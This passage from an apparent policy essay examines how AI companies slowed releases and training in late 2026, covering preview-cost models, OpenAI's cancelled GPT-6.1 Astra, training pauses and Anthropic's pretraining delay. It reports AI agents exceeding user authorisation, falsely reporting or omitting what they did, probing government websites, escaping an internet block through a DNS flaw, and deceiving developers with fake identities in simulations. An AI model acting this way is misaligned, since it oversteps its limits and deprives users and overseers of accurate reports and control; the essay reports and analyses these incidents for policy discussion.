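The inputs are also uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 estimated the weekly chances from benchmark results while playing five imaginary security experts. No public data show what a week's delay costs an AI company, so the researchers tried a range of values and chose one in the middle. They also assume that defenders can see exactly how far attackers have got, which makes the defence look more effective than it would be, and that attackers care only about doing damage, which exaggerates the harm.

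Two other assumptions matter more for a company with rivals. The first is that there is only one AI company. If a competitor gave everyone an equally capable model in week six, attackers would catch up then, and the company would lose sales during the remaining 18 weeks of its preview without adding protection. The second is that the company treats defenders' losses as its own. Under the researchers' cost assumption, a 24-week preview costs the company 1.2 units and saves defenders about 3.5, where one unit is the damage from a week of attacks on an unpatched flaw. A company that counted only a third of defenders' savings would do better to release its AI model immediately than to wait 24 weeks, though a shorter preview might still be worthwhile. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a company may choose a shorter preview than would be best for society, and they leave competition between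 companies to later work.

A preview also protects mainly against misuse by outsiders. It does little about a model that misbehaves on its own, because the approved partners would encounter the problem first. OpenAI faced this kind of problem in September.

### The model OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra early in September 2026 and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, later that month. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the pace as breakneck. GPT-6.1 Astra was to follow in October, and observers expected it to be much better at handling tasks without human help. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite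 Meet the Bar'*).

GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. One tested whether it did only what the user had authorised, and the other whether it reported its actions truthfully. The two faults are worse together, because a user can undo the damage if an agent oversteps its instructions and admits it, but may not know that anything went wrong if the report is false.

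The faults also seem connected to the improvement OpenAI wanted to sell. Jain said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Customers want an agent that doesn't give up at the first obstacle, but the same persistence can lead it to treat a missing permission as an obstacle to overcome.

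Testing changed the outcome for GPT-6.1 Astra, but it had not done so for OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update. After that update, OpenAI promised to let bad behaviour block a launch, and Astra is the clearest known case of the company keeping that promise.

OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 came at a bad time for sales, the day before DevDay, its conference for software developers. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. But OpenAI kept the base model, which it planned to use for later versions of GPT-6, so it lost only one variant and the post-training that went into it. Abandoning a new base model would have been a much larger loss. Because variants can share a base model, companies can release them quickly and lose less when they cancel one.

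OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. This is similar to, but less serious than, hiding unauthorised actions, one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI said that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions.

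GPT-6 Astra was itself a questionable baseline. On the day of the cancellation, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In one kind of attack, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. A company that checks each model against the last one can catch a decline, as OpenAI did, and still sell a model with serious faults.

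### OpenAI's two training pauses

Three days before the cancellation, OpenAI had announced a pause in training its latest models. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two of the incidents. In one, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data, though they collected only public information. In the other, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Transluce, an outside evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website, but OpenAI did not confirm this.

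*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as new problems appeared. It had already stopped once that summer, after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

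OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, after an 11-day suspension, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Experimental models had got around an earlier block by using a flaw in DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. An 11-day suspension would have started on 20 September, five days before the announcement, so either OpenAI had stopped some of the work before telling the public or one of the reported dates is wrong.

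Le Recul, a French site that checks AI companies' promises, reports in *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026) that OpenAI released a new model four days after suspending training and rated it "critical" for cybersecurity. The site says the suspension also covered evaluation. If so, OpenAI's researchers may have lost some time for safety tests as well as for improving the models.

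As with the attack on Hugging Face, longer testing before public release would not have prevented the incidents on government websites or the DNS breach. Blocking internet access was a more direct remedy.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In the second part of "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main aims were to improve the model's alignment and to better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which he said that no safety or security incident had led to the decision.

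Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay in its next launch would use up about half that lead.

The effect on AI development looks much smaller. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, based on a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's staff can keep running experiments and improving existing models during the delay. Final training runs also use only a small part of research computing, as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI.

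Amodei and Lifland can both be right. A delay in pretraining can push back a product by weeks, at a real cost in sales, while hardly slowing the research behind later models. The estimate also measures only when dangerous capabilities arrive. Six weeks of security work could make the next model much harder to steal, even if those capabilities arrived no later.

Anthropic made a second commitment that may slow research more. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law setting this waiting period at 60 to 90 days for every leading company. The table shows how much each measure would delay certain milestones, assuming companies kept to the waiting periods throughout.

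| Measure | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (60-day wait) |

The first two columns of delays come from Lifland, and the last comes from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Both used the AI Futures Project's model, so the last column is not an independent check on the first two. Gould and Bostock explain that a waiting period adds little delay because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. All these numbers are medians from very wide ranges.

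Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström considers the 14-day commitment hopelessly short by that standard (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Lifland also wants a longer wait but sees some value in a company practising the technique before a law requires it.

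### Why the companies could afford to wait

Incidents had given OpenAI strong reasons to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had just warned federal agencies about its own agents, and AI executives were due to meet Trump the day after the cancellation. An October launch of a model known to be more deceptive would have been hard to defend to the government or to business customers. OpenAI may have acted out of commercial interest as well as concern about safety, and the evidence doesn't distinguish between these motives.

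The administration restricted GPT-5.6 in June to keep hacking tools away from spies and criminals, but it did not want a general slowdown. When asked about one in September, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China.

Companies could also see that their main rivals had similar problems. By late September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slower pace. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that safety problems had slowed OpenAI that autumn by about as much as Anthropic was now delaying, and that Chinese companies were falling further behind. The commenter was an outsider guessing at Anthropic's reasoning, but the argument fits the race models in which a company loses less by waiting when its rivals wait too.

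Many people building these systems doubted that companies could slow down much on their own. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its progress. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting a common pace. The events of that autumn partly support this view, since companies did slow down on their own, but only for days or weeks.

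Rivals also need to believe that a pause is real. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. From outside, that would look the same as a safety delay. This weakens the mutual restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's models, because a company's training schedule is much harder to see than its launches. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. They would be well placed to check a claimed safety pause if Anthropic let them publish their findings.

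### Publicity, regulatory capture and the cost of caution

Safety announcements can attract customers and investors, so some people are suspicious of them. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading on the day Amodei published his essay. They had fallen below their $83 offering price the week before. One morning's trading can't show why people bought, but investors didn't treat a six-week delay as a disaster.

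Jackson expected people to accuse OpenAI of cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra to stir up interest. He accepts that dramatic talk from AI executives has made their products seem more powerful, but he thinks many people in the industry sincerely believe in the dangers. He also points to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk about safety. A company seeking easy publicity would probably not have announced, on the eve of its own conference, that its newest model deceived people.

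The charge of regulatory capture is that leading companies ask for rules because their smaller competitors will struggle to meet them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that Anthropic had faced this accusation before over its support for regulation. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, repeated it about the November plan. The plan would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones.

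Other parts of the plan fit the accusation less well. The waiting period would mostly affect companies with the most advanced models, including Anthropic. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes passages in which Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted protection would have good reason to ask for the opposite on both points.

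Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about state laws and lawsuits but criticises Anthropic's wider strategy of leading by example. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off, because Anthropic's example falls well short of what safety requires while its models push other developers to race.

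Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the GPT-6.1 decision but calls it "incredibly worrying" that a private company made it. Anthropic could have taken advantage of the gap in OpenAI's schedule, and Google, xAI and Meta, which were behind, had even more to gain by launching quickly. Amodei's November plan would let the government block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports that power but expects disputes over its use, because nobody can yet measure the risks well enough to settle them.
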